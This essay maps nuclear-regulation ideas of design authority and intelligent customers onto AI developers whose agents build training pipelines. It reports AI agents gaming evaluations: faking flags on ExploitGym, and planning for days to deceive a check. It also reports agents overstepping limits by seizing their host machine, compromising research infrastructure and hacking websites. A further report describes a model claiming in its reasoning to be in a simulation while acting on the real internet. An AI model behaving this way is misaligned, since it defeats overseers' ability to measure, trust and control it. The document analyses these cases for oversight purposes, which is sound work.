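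How developers treat their own agents also counts against this category. A licensee may supervise embedded contractors just as it supervises its employees. But Raj reports that on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, an automatic monitor checks every action by an agent before it takes effect, which would be a strange way to treat a trusted engineer.

An AI system that built most of a data pipeline may in practice resemble a responsible designer, because people go to it for the details. But ONR does not count a responsible designer's knowledge as the licensee's own, so any information the AI system held about the copies would not count towards the developer's capability. The design authority would need to know enough to see that a faster way of removing duplicates could weaken the model's refusals.

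An in-house model has no separate organisation behind it to accept the duty or sign the contract. A responsible designer's role should also shrink over time, but the AI systems' share of the work at Anthropic is growing. However, where a responsible designer did not produce the original design, ONR wants the design authority to take special care to verify that designer's competence. A developer should probably take the same care when it replaces one model with a newer one and asks the newer one to maintain code that the older one wrote.

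ONR's guides on design authority and intelligent customers barely cover the last category, tools. The closest passage is in the list of design knowledge, which includes understanding how the design organisations validated their computer codes. A program that calculates stresses in a pipe applies a known method within a known range, and the engineer chooses the method and is responsible for the result. If the agent is a tool, the engineer who set it to work on the pipeline should have known about the copies, or found out before she accepted the change.

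Agents working at AL3, under close direction, are perhaps similar enough to tools to be treated as such. The comparison is weaker at AL4. Anthropic says that people still supply the goal for engineering work but no longer need to supply the method. In April 2026 it reported on a project in which people chose an open research problem and the way of scoring the results, and agents designed every experiment themselves, which no stress analysis program does. The agents did not completely replace a research team, because their findings did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

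| If the AI system is a... | The knowledge must lie with... | The developer would have to show... | An in-house model does not fit because... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | The developer's staff, in enough depth to specify, challenge and accept the work | A policy on what it gives to AI systems, a check of their competence, and control of each piece of work | There is no contract and no second party to share accountability |
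| Embedded contractor | The developer's organisation, which could include the AI system | Training, competence tests, line management and succession plans, as for staff | ONR means individual people, and developers supervise agents quite differently |
| Responsible designer | The AI system for detail, and the design authority for the design as a whole | A formal duty to maintain the knowledge, a right to inspect it, and a plan for losing it | No separate organisation can take on the duty |
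| Tool | The people who use it | Validation for the intended use, and users who understand the method and its limits | The agent often chooses the method |

A developer's staff need the most knowledge if it classes its agents as tools, and the least if it classes them as members of the team. The developer may like the word "tools" because it sounds modest and leaves people plainly in charge. An inspector should therefore be suspicious of a developer that calls its agents tools when asked who is responsible, but colleagues when asked why nobody on the staff understands the code.

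The same developer may also need several categories at once, so it makes more sense to classify each kind of work than to look for one label for the model. A researcher who asks an agent to tidy a chart is using a tool, but if she asks another to redesign the data pipeline overnight, she is doing something much closer to hiring a design firm.

### A company that designs, builds and runs its own plant

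ONR's categories fit badly partly because they rest on the assumption that specialist help comes from outside, whereas a frontier developer designs and trains its own model and usually runs it too. The closest arrangement in the nuclear industry is build-own-operate, in which one company designs, builds, owns and runs a power station. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, is doing this at Akkuyu in Turkey.

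Build-own-operate largely avoids the incomplete handover that concerned the IAEA's safety group, because the designers and operators belong to the same corporate group. However, they may work for different companies within it. ONR expects the licensee itself to be the controlling mind, so the licensee has to secure the knowledge for itself, even if its parent company already has it.

By this comparison, the standard for a frontier developer is stricter in one respect, because a developer that built its own model has no vendor to ask. An ordinary licensee can say that the reactor vendor knows why a certain valve closes in four seconds, and can produce the contract that entitles it to ask. If the developer's staff and records do not contain the reason for some feature of the training pipeline, the only remaining source may be the AI system that wrote it.

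When an agent doing design work finishes a change, a person becomes responsible for it, so a handover takes place inside the company. When BAE Systems passed the Nimrod safety case to the Ministry of Defence, there were at least reports to read and meetings where somebody could have asked about the open hazards. With agents, the company may merge thousands of changes with much less formality unless it deliberately adds similar steps.

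The analogy is limited because a reactor's basic design stays fixed for decades, while an AI developer may replace a model within months and change its pipeline every day. The developer's design authority would probably have to look after the pipeline more than any single model. Nuclear designers are also people, whom a licensee can train, qualify and promote into its design authority. The build-own-operate arrangement doesn't help decide whether an AI system could take their place.

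### Whether people must hold the knowledge

ONR's guides can be read either as requiring people to hold the capability or as allowing the organisation as a whole, including its AI systems, to hold it.

The wording strongly supports the people-only reading. Licence condition 12 applies the standard of competence to "persons". ONR describes the nuclear baseline as expressing "the people safety case", and it tells licensees to allow for leave, training and sickness when they work out how many staff they need. Inspectors should check that the licensee has enough of its own employees to maintain its intelligent customer and design authority capability. ONR also tells inspectors to take into account European regulators' common standards, which say a licensee should always have enough competent in-house staff to understand the plant's design, its operation and the basis of its licence.

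A better argument than the wording is that the check on a piece of work should not share the work's weaknesses. ONR says that one person should not both carry out an activity and oversee it. If Claude writes a change and the developer also relies on Claude to understand it, a mistake in Claude's understanding of the pipeline can affect both the change and the developer's understanding of it. A separate copy of the model might catch some errors, but it would still tend to miss those that follow from beliefs the two copies share.

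The other reading also has some support in ONR's guidance. ONR says that being an intelligent customer is a function of the licensee as a whole, and it defines core safety capability as "knowledge, experience and resources", which is broader than "staff". Its guide to design authorities counts information and records as knowledge, alongside expertise. ONR decides what belongs in the nuclear baseline by looking at a role's responsibilities, not the attributes of whoever fills it. It also lets licensees use unfamiliar structures, provided those structures perform the required functions.

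The purpose of the rules may also favour this reading. The IAEA group was worried about losing knowledge when people retire, which an AI system does not do. It can also read the whole codebase, which no engineer can, and answer questions about any of it at any hour. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, work that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic attributes this partly to the difficulty people have holding so much unfamiliar context in their heads. If the aim is for the organisation to know its own design, it seems perverse to ignore the part of the organisation that knows it best.

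ONR does say that the idea of a design authority relates to the attributes of the organisation, but it adds that those attributes are made up of "the collective capabilities of individual post holders", which fits poorly with this reading. That wording does not quite exclude an AI system, because the people who wrote it were not thinking about one, but it is hard to read "post holders" as including software.

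### What regulators have said about AI

ONR has mainly treated AI as something a nuclear site might use. In 2024, ONR and the Canadian and American nuclear regulators published a paper on AI in nuclear applications. They suggested considering both how serious the consequences of an AI system's failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. By that approach, an agent that leads work on a safety-related part of a pipeline deserves much closer attention than one that drafts a memo. That closer attention would not by itself mean that the agent's knowledge can count as the licensee's.

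The Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), comes closer to answering the question. It implements ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One principle calls for clear human responsibility for AI systems and defined means of human control throughout their lives. Another calls for the relevant individuals to have an appropriate understanding of the systems and their outputs. The ministry wrote these principles for AI that the armed forces develop and use, and "appropriate" leaves much to judgement. Even so, the principles make people responsible for AI systems and expect people to understand them, which fits the ministry's practice of authorising a named post-holder for the design of a reactor.

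### Control when the AI system is under suspicion

The stated purpose of the core safety capability is "enduring control and oversight" of safety. That phrase is a better guide than the word "persons" because it gives the reason for the requirement.

An AI system could help with the "enduring" part if the company keeps the system available and its explanations are reliable, though neither is certain. On this point alone, a developer with good records and a well-tested model might do better than one that depends on three engineers who could resign at any time.

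Control is more difficult. The developer most needs to understand its pipeline when something has gone wrong, which is also when the AI system may be the suspected cause. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with significant extra restrictions. In August OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it confined the model to more secure research environments. If a developer relied on such a model for its knowledge of the design, restricting the model would also limit the developer's access to that knowledge just when it needed to investigate.

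The developer could consult a different model, and OpenAI's experience gives this some support. In the week after the August restrictions, OpenAI allocated 59 per cent less computing power to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed, but greater use of other models made up about 85 per cent of the drop. Researchers had found other uses for the computers, but these figures do not show that the other models understood what Astra had built. The other models might also share Astra's faults if OpenAI trained them on similar data with similar methods.

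Oversight also requires someone to decide whether to believe the AI system. Suppose the developer asks its model whether the faster de-duplication step is safe, and the model replies that it is. If nobody on the staff knows about the deliberate copies, the answer will sound reasonable. Asking a second model may help, but someone must choose between the two when they disagree. At some point a person has to judge the answers using knowledge that did not come from the models.

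The people-only reading therefore seems closer to ONR's purpose, and it is less demanding than it sounds. A developer could let its AI systems hold much of the detail, as a licensee does with a responsible designer. The developer would not count that knowledge, however valuable, as its own capability. It would also record its dependence on the systems as a vulnerability, as ONR expects a licensee to do with a specialist contractor who would be hard to replace. People would still have to fill the posts responsible for specifying the work, accepting it and ruling on changes. At least one of them would have to know why the copies were there, though not all would need to be able to rewrite the de-duplication step.

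## Testing whether staff know how the model was built

If people must hold the knowledge, an inspector needs a way to check whether they do. The inspector could question them on the eight kinds of design knowledge that ONR expects of a design authority, a list ONR took almost unchanged from the IAEA group's 2003 report. Job titles are little help, and someone who has just read an AI-written summary can sound well informed in a short conversation.

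The list covers working knowledge, which is what someone must know to change a system and predict the effect without asking its maker. Taking one change and asking eight questions about it is the easiest way to see what the list would require of a frontier developer.

### A change to the reward signal

Suppose a developer is using reinforcement learning to train a model to do office work on a computer. The model attempts many tasks, and the training process gives each attempt a score, called the reward signal, and makes behaviour that scores well more likely. At first the model earns one point for finishing a task and nothing for failing.

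Users of the previous version complained that it asked too many questions. An agent therefore proposes deducting 0.05 points for each question. It exempts questions asked just before an irreversible action, such as deleting a folder, and writes a small classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) to recognise those actions. A second agent tries penalties of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 on a small model and recommends 0.05. A third reviews the code. An engineer reads in a one-page summary that questions fell by 40 per cent with no loss of task success. She clicks "approve", and the third agent merges the change.

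The change is sensible, the agents tested it and a person approved it. The inspector wants to know what the developer's staff understand about the change.

| Knowledge on ONR's list | In a nuclear plant | In a training pipeline | Question about the reward change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the design is as it is | Why the emergency machines start in a certain order | Reasons for the choice of data, rewards and settings, and for rejecting the alternatives | Why 0.05, and why change the reward instead of the model's instructions? |
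| The research behind it | Tests of fuel, materials and coolant flow | The experiments and papers behind a choice, including the failures | How many versions did the agents try, and on what size of model? |
| Design inputs | Required performance, engineering codes, earthquake loads, fit with other systems | Required behaviour, safety policies, what each part of the pipeline may see | When must the model still ask, and what text does the reward code read? |
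| Design outputs and limits | Specifications, operating limits, criteria for failure | Final settings, the range tested, results that would halt training or release | What result would make you undo the change? |
| Design calculations, and the ability to reproduce them | Stress and cooling calculations | The training runs and analyses that show a change works | Can you show that the penalty caused the fall in questions? |
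| Verification methods and acceptance criteria | Inspections, tests, validation of computer codes | Evaluations, code tests, checks on graders and classifiers | How often does the classifier miss an action that nobody can undo? |
| Assumptions | How operators will run the plant, how much radiation its steel will absorb | Who will use the model, for how long, and with which safeguards running | Whom does the model ask when it works overnight? |
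| Implications of operating experience | What faults and wear mean for the design | What complaints and odd behaviour mean for the next training run | What have users reported since, and what did you change because of it? |

### What good and bad answers look like

An engineer who knows why the penalty is 0.05 might say that 0.02 barely changed anything, while at 0.10 the model stopped asking which of two similarly named files the user wanted and guessed instead. She might add that the team tried written instructions first, but the model stopped following them in long tasks. With this knowledge, she can predict roughly what would happen if a colleague doubled the penalty. "The agent's tests found that 0.05 was best" is true but a bad answer, because it gives her no basis for that prediction.

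A link to a folder of four hundred runs doesn't show that the engineer knows the research either. She should know how many versions the agents tried, because agents can easily run many experiments, and if they tried forty versions and reported the best one, some of the improvement is probably luck. She should also know about the embarrassing failures, such as a version in which the model avoided the penalty by turning its questions into statements ("I'll use the March figures unless you object") and carrying on without waiting for a reply.

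Design inputs are easier to overlook. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often want to keep the reward code from reading it, because a model that loses points for what it writes there may learn to leave out its intentions. The new code in the example scans the model's text for questions. If it also scans the chain of thought, the model loses points for questions that appear only in its reasoning. A good answer therefore includes which text the code reads and which requirement determines that. The company also needs to have decided whether the code should read the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* attributes one such exposure, in Claude Opus 4, to Anthropic's unclear priorities about whether it wanted to avoid training against the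 chain of thought.

When asked about limits, staff may say that a problem would show up on the dashboard. The inspector should then ask what number would count as a problem. A good answer might be that the team will undo the change if the model takes more than one irreversible action in 10,000 without asking, and it would include a reason for that figure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case with no such limit. In November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, which did not look especially alarming at the time. That was a reasonable reaction to a harmless habit, but for behaviour that could do harm, the company needs to decide beforehand how large a rise is alarming.

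The classifier is the weak point for verification in the example. A good answer would be that two people labelled 500 irreversible actions by hand, and the classifier missed 3 per cent of them, mostly emails, because the agent had treated sending an email as routine. "All the tests passed" is a bad answer from someone who cannot name anything the tests check. Agents can write hundreds of small, bespoke software routines, which ONR warns can undermine the safety of a design when they multiply without control or formal validation.

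According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's reward code mistakenly had access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, and nobody noticed it for a long time. Redwood proposes a simple test, which is to change only the chain of thought and see whether the reward changes. It estimates that noticing the fault should have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch most such faults would take a couple of person-weeks to build. It speculates that several groups were building training tasks in parallel and none was responsible for checking them all. OpenAI made a similar mistake with some of its models. It has since built an automatic detection system and used it to scan earlier training runs, as described in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally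 grading CoT during RL”*.

Assumptions are the hardest to ask about, because people don't notice most of the ones they make. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which an AI system earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the system learned to run to the right regardless of where the coin was. The reward change in the example depends on somebody being there to answer the model's questions. A model that has learned to ask less may just carry on if a customer leaves it working overnight.

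Staff may also assume that a safeguard works everywhere when it does not. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. An engineer could reasonably, but wrongly, have believed that the filters covered all traffic. Staff who say they made no assumptions are therefore always giving a bad answer, and a good answer lists the assumptions and describes how somebody checked them.

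OpenAI's investigation of the goblins is also the best public example of learning from operating experience. Mentions of goblins became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. It found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward meant to encourage that personality gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The words then spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused model-written answers as training examples.

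ONR expects a licensee that finds a design fault to work out what to do about existing designs, future designs and the design process itself. OpenAI acted on each by retiring the personality, removing the reward, filtering the training data and building new tools for auditing models. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It had the same tendency to mention goblins, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product to suppress the mentions. An inspector should therefore ask which models are already in training with the fault.

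### Reproducing a training result

In a footnote, ONR lets a licensee rely on its responsible designer to reproduce design calculations, but this does not excuse gaps in the rest of the list. The IAEA group also expects a responsible designer to have all eight kinds of knowledge for its own part of the plant. A developer that built its model in-house has no such firm to rely on. Its agents can launch the training runs, but someone on the staff has to know which run would answer a given question and whether it did.

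An engineer can repeat a pump calculation on a laptop. The nearest equivalent for the reward change is to train a model again, and how she does that determines how much it costs and how much it proves. As a rough example, suppose the original training stage used 2,000 AI chips for ten days at $2 per chip per hour. That comes to 480,000 chip-hours, or a little under $1 million.

A full rerun uses the same code, data and settings, and costs as much as the original run. The result will probably not be identical, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. In reinforcement learning, a small early difference can also change which attempts the model learns from later. The developer therefore has to decide in advance how close the two results must be. A successful rerun shows that the records are complete and that the original result was not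 a fluke or an invention, but not that the team has the right explanation for it. Like a checker who follows the originator's method, a rerun repeats the original's omissions, so if the original tests included no overnight work, the rerun will not include any either.

A smaller-scale rerun repeats the experiment with a smaller model. At a hundredth of the computing power, it would cost about $10,000, so a team could do one every week. It shows the direction of the effect at that size, but the effect may not carry over to a full-scale model, as with the findings of Anthropic's agents. This is a particular danger when testing rewards, because a small model may be too weak to discover the trick of disguising questions as statements. Repeating the run at several sizes helps, though a larger model can still do something that none of the smaller ones did.

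An ablation removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged. The engineer continues training twice from a copy of the model saved just before the change, once with the penalty and once without it. This is the most direct test of whether the penalty caused the fall in questions. If each run lasts a tenth as long as the original stage, the two runs together cost about $200,000.

One pair of runs is rarely enough, because identical runs differ by chance. If the success rate of identical runs has a standard deviation of two percentage points, three runs on each side give a 95 per cent margin of error of about four and a half points on the difference. A test could therefore show "no loss of task success" when the true loss is three points. Testing every combination of the penalty and the exemption takes four kinds of run, and testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024.

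No developer will do this for every change, just as a nuclear licensee does not recalculate its whole plant every year. An inspector could choose a few past changes and ask for an ablation of each. The engineer should write down what she expects before each run starts, because the run alone tests only the model. If she predicts that questions will return to their old level and that success will stay about the same, and is right on several changes in a row, she probably has working knowledge.

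The request also tests the developer's records, because repeating a run requires the exact code, data, settings and saved model, and the same version of any other model used as a grader. If an outside supplier has retired that grader, nobody can repeat the run exactly.

OpenAI's account of the goblins gives strong evidence, though a little short of an ablation. Its researchers measured how often goblins appeared during training with and without the "Nerdy" instructions, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. They concluded that the evidence "suggests" the habit had transferred. OpenAI then sensibly removed the reward and filtered the data, but because it did both together, the repair does not show how much each contributed.

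### What remains in logs, agents and memories

Suppose someone wants to remove the exemption for irreversible actions six months later because it slows the model down. Where would they find out what the exemption was for?

The logs should contain the code, the test results and the name of the engineer who approved them. If the developer also keeps the agents' proposals, the record also includes a stated reason. This is a better record than many human teams leave, and an agent can search it quickly. When OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs with and without the creature words, the faulty reward stood out immediately. But OpenAI was counting uses of "goblin" only because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked colleagues to include the word in a check.

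Logs also go unread. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records.

An inspector should also treat an agent's written reasons as evidence about why it did something, and compare them with what it did. Anthropic found that during its cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. The model had clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this.

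The agent that proposed the exemption may keep nothing once its session ends. A fresh copy can read the logs and give a fluent explanation, but it is reconstructing the reasons from records that staff could also read. Anything the first agent considered but did not write down is lost. If the developer has since replaced the model, the new one may not make the same choice.

People remember things that nobody thinks of logging, such as a colleague's worry about overnight jobs, or a run that failed so quickly that it never got a write-up. They also forget, misremember and leave. In this case the engineer had little to remember, because she was not there when the second agent rejected a penalty of 0.10, and she can recall only the one-page summary. People who did such work themselves acquired this knowledge without trying, but a developer that delegates the work has to arrange for somebody to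 learn how it was done.

The IAEA group makes the design authority responsible for restoring design knowledge if the organisation has lost it. In a training pipeline, that would often mean running ablations to find out what an old component does, at roughly the prices above. Learning the reason before she approves the change would take the engineer perhaps an hour.

### Examining a random sample

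The inspector should draw a random sample of changes. A single well-rehearsed example is weak evidence, because the developer may have chosen the change its staff know best.

The first step is to define what goes into the draw, which might be every change to data, rewards, training settings and evaluations that the developer merged in the past six months. The inspector should draw from the code and settings themselves rather than a register of decisions, because agents make many choices that nobody registers. The developer then names the person who knows each selected change best. She gets an hour with the code and the raw logs, but no help from an AI system, and answers questions like those in the table, including one where she predicts the effect of some alteration. Two outside experts separately grade her answers against a standard they wrote beforehand.

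Suppose that staff cannot explain a share p of all the changes. The chance that a random change gets a good explanation is 1 − p, so the chance that n of them all do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If staff explain all of 20 sampled changes, the upper bound on the share of changes they cannot explain is about 14 per cent. If they explain all of 59, the bound is 5 per cent, and the inspector would need 299 to bring it down to 1 per cent. One failure among 59 raises it from 5 to about 8 per cent. The true share may be much lower, but with a bound of 5 per cent, a system with 2,000 changes could still include up to 100 that nobody can explain.

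Grading errors loosen the bound. If the experts pass a fifth of the bad answers, the inspector has to divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it from 14 per cent to about 17. Experts could pass even more bad answers from engineers who talk well, which is another reason to ask for predictions that somebody can check.

The formula also treats all changes alike, although most are trivial and a few could ruin the model. The inspector can take a separate sample of 59 from the changes to rewards and safety training, so that the 5 per cent bound applies to those. Random sampling can still miss rare faults. Redwood Research argues that looking at 100 random samples of what the reward code reads would probably have exposed the fault in Mythos Preview. The arithmetic supports this, since 100 draws would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of catching a fault that affects 8 per cent of samples. But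 an earlier fault, in Claude Opus 4.6, affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, so 100 draws would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Those samples were concentrated near the end of training, where Redwood thinks they could still have affected the model's behaviour. It suggests directing some of the auditing at influential parts of training like this.

Interactions between changes are a bigger gap. Staff could correctly explain both the question penalty and a separate reward for finishing quickly without noticing that together they teach the model to skip its safety checks. Two thousand changes make almost two million pairs, so a random draw would mostly produce pairs of unrelated changes. The inspector would do better to choose pairs that affect the same behaviour and ask staff what happens when both apply. That choice depends on the inspector's judgement, so the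 formula no longer gives a bound.

The pass rate can also make a fragile organisation look stronger than it is. If one engineer gives 50 of the 59 answers, the developer passes but loses most of its knowledge when she resigns. The inspector should record who gave each answer and how good it was.

### Whether anybody understood the model before

An obvious objection is that nobody has ever passed a test like this. People wrote all the code for earlier models and still could not say what the models' billions of numerical weights were doing. If developers never understood their product, it may seem odd to complain that they are losing their understanding of it.

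The objection conflates two kinds of knowledge. Process knowledge covers how the developer made the model, including the data, the rewards, the tests and the reasons for them. Product knowledge covers what the finished weights compute and why they produce a particular answer. For a reactor the two are close, because the drawings show the reactor itself. Training pipeline code describes only the procedure that produces the model, so a person can understand every line and still be surprised by how the model behaves.

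Product knowledge has improved through interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced some of the steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, took to reach its answers. They got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that a model's account of its own working can be wrong. When they asked how it had added two numbers, its answer described the school method of carrying the one, but it had actually used separate routes for the approximate total and the last digit.

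In another Anthropic experiment that month, researchers secretly trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward signal, and four teams tried to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. Later work listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* includes Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own internal activity in plain English. Their developers tested whether they could uncover misalignment introduced by fine-tuning.

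These methods can catch some faults, but they are far from explaining a frontier model the way an engineer explains a pump, so for now process knowledge is more important. OpenAI traced the goblins by looking at usage, rewards and training data, and its account does not mention reading the weights. If interpretability improves much further, a developer might be able to inspect the finished model directly and care less about how it was built, but it would then need people who could understand the inspection.

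On the process side, a good team that wrote its own code could have met most of ONR's list. It could have given its reasons, described the experiments behind them, stated the requirements, explained its tests and, if it had the money, repeated a run. It could set limits only by testing, so it would know only that nobody had yet seen the model fail within them. No team could have calculated the finished model's behaviour from its weights, so staff cannot lose that ability by handing the work to agents.

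Knowledge of why the design was chosen is most at risk, because the rejected alternatives disappear when the agent's session ends. Knowledge of failed experiments and assumptions is nearly as vulnerable. Knowledge of design inputs should survive better as long as people still set the requirements. The ability to repeat a run may even improve, since agents can keep more orderly records than tired researchers.

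Human teams may not have fully understood their own work either. Many settings in older pipelines are probably there because somebody copied them from an earlier project. An inspector can test this by adding changes made before the developer used agents to the sample, if the people who made them still work there. If staff can explain 60 per cent of the old changes and 55 per cent of the new ones, the developer has a serious problem that it cannot attribute to its agents.

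## Specifying and supervising work done by AI systems

The staff who can explain past changes also have to commission new work. An intelligent customer has five tasks, and four of them come before there is finished work to accept or refuse. These are recognizing that work is needed, specifying it, setting its standards and supervising it. A developer that gives work to agents still has to do all four, and an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how each can go wrong.

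### Noticing that something needs work

ONR's inspectors look for evidence of poor work by contractors, and ask whether the licensee spotted it and learned from it.

A frontier developer learns what to fix from evaluations, complaints and logs, and agents can read far more of these than people can. Staff can choose what to fix, rank a list that agents have drafted, or let agents start on whatever they find. The last option is the fastest, but then the company works only on problems that appear in its records. If a model gives bad advice to people who don't know enough to complain, an agent reading complaints will never raise the problem.

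Sometimes the records contain the problem and nobody acts on it. OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before July 2026. Some probably have no solution, because not every flaw gives an attacker a way in. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test, which was a good reason to check it. Of the tasks that agents later discussed while planning to cheat, 93 per cent were among these 198.

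### How an agent can hit a target and miss its purpose

An inspector will ask how the developer arrived at its specification, which is usually an instruction, a numerical target or both. The customer picks a target because, in the cases she has considered, a good score means the work has served its purpose. An agent that tries hundreds of methods will reach cases she has not considered. If a few of those raise the score without serving the purpose, a search that keeps whatever scores best will tend to find them. The risk is greatest when the target is difficult or impossible to reach by doing the work as intended.

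ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw, and a model passes by returning a secret string called a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had worked out within hours how to produce flags without exploiting anything. As the investigators understood it, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed, and OpenAI would have overestimated their skill. But the agents had read the paper describing the test, which mentions a further check on how a model obtained the flag. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, which OpenAI had not implemented.

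Written instructions have the same weakness. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent was instructed to publish a post on a mock social media site and make the post show a particular time. The interface had no way to set the time, so the agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time from there. It received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

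A human contractor who found the job impossible would probably have phoned the customer. ONR expects both sides to ensure that any contract variation is properly thought through and assessed for its effect on safety. An agent can ask for a variation only if the developer gives it a way to do so. A specification for agents should therefore state what the work is for, which methods are forbidden and what to do if the task cannot be done without them. In training, an honest report of failure must also score higher than success by a forbidden method, or the training will undermine the specification.

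### Agents that do safety research to order

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows how much agents can do with a careful specification. The team, from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, chose ten ways a model can misbehave, including deception, telling users what they want to hear and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each, they picked three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for the agents to improve on and held back another that the agents never saw.

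The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up, then trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result. The rules barred the agents from using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model, and excluded any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

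They defined the score on each benchmark as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A rise from 60 to 80 per cent therefore closes half the gap. The combined score is the geometric mean of the three benchmarks, which is the cube root of the fractions multiplied together. A method that closes 80 per cent of two gaps and none of the third scores zero, whereas its ordinary average would be 53 per cent. Using the geometric mean removed the obvious shortcut of neglecting the hardest test.

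On all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the benchmark they had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised only a single benchmark, however, the improvement did not generalise. Much of the success therefore depended on the people who chose the measures.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard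 deviation of two points, the best score would be about five points too high.

The paper presents the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the measures, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. A developer may therefore lose little by not specifying the method, at least where it can measure success this well.

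### What people still have to know if agents propose the targets

The division of labour may not last. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anybody to test, so the agents have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation of models will have, and building a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test. Under both proposals, AI systems would do part of the specifying.

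*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why that could be dangerous. Even if agents don't sabotage the research, it argues, much of the work is so hard to judge that convincing results could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues reply that their tasks are comparatively safe to automate, because they use measures fixed in advance to decide whether a method works. This is a good answer as long as people choose the measures and have reason to trust them. But if an agent writes both the test and the fix, it can miss the same case in both.

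Suppose an agent proposes to measure deception by putting a model under pressure and counting its false statements. Someone on staff needs to notice that a model can also deceive with true but misleading statements, or by not mentioning that a test failed. People probably learn to find such counterexamples mainly by building tests and watching models get around them.

A developer could maintain the skill by having staff write some tests without help and compare them with the tests the agents propose. An inspector could check for it by asking staff, before the work starts, to describe a result that would score well but that they would still reject. If they can't, they have approved someone else's specification without understanding it.

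### Setting standards for the work

The engineers replacing the cooling pump can choose among established engineering codes. Training pipelines have no comparable codes, so a developer has to write its own rules, borrow public benchmarks or let agents follow the conventions of the existing codebase. The last option takes little effort, but the agents also repeat old mistakes.

Chen and colleagues set one standard that other developers could adopt. Each agent had to write up its method before seeing any results, and an automated reviewer rejected the method if the code differed materially from it. This prevents an agent from inventing a reason for its results and gives staff a description of the method to read.

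The rule on general abilities is looser. It disqualified a method only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the trained model's score fell entirely below the original model's score. On a test of 500 questions where the original scores 70 per cent, that interval extends about four points either way, so a drop of three points would pass. That may be acceptable once, but ten changes that each lowered the score by three points would take it from 70 to 40 per cent. Whoever sets such a standard should know how large a drop it allows.

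The standard should also be higher for more dangerous work. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products, because it could not measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to try. This was a sensible reason to switch off the safeguards that block dangerous requests, but not to reduce monitoring, which can be done without blocking the model. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on everyday coding within the company and done less of it on research runs, although the research runs were more dangerous.

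### What OpenAI's staff knew in July 2026

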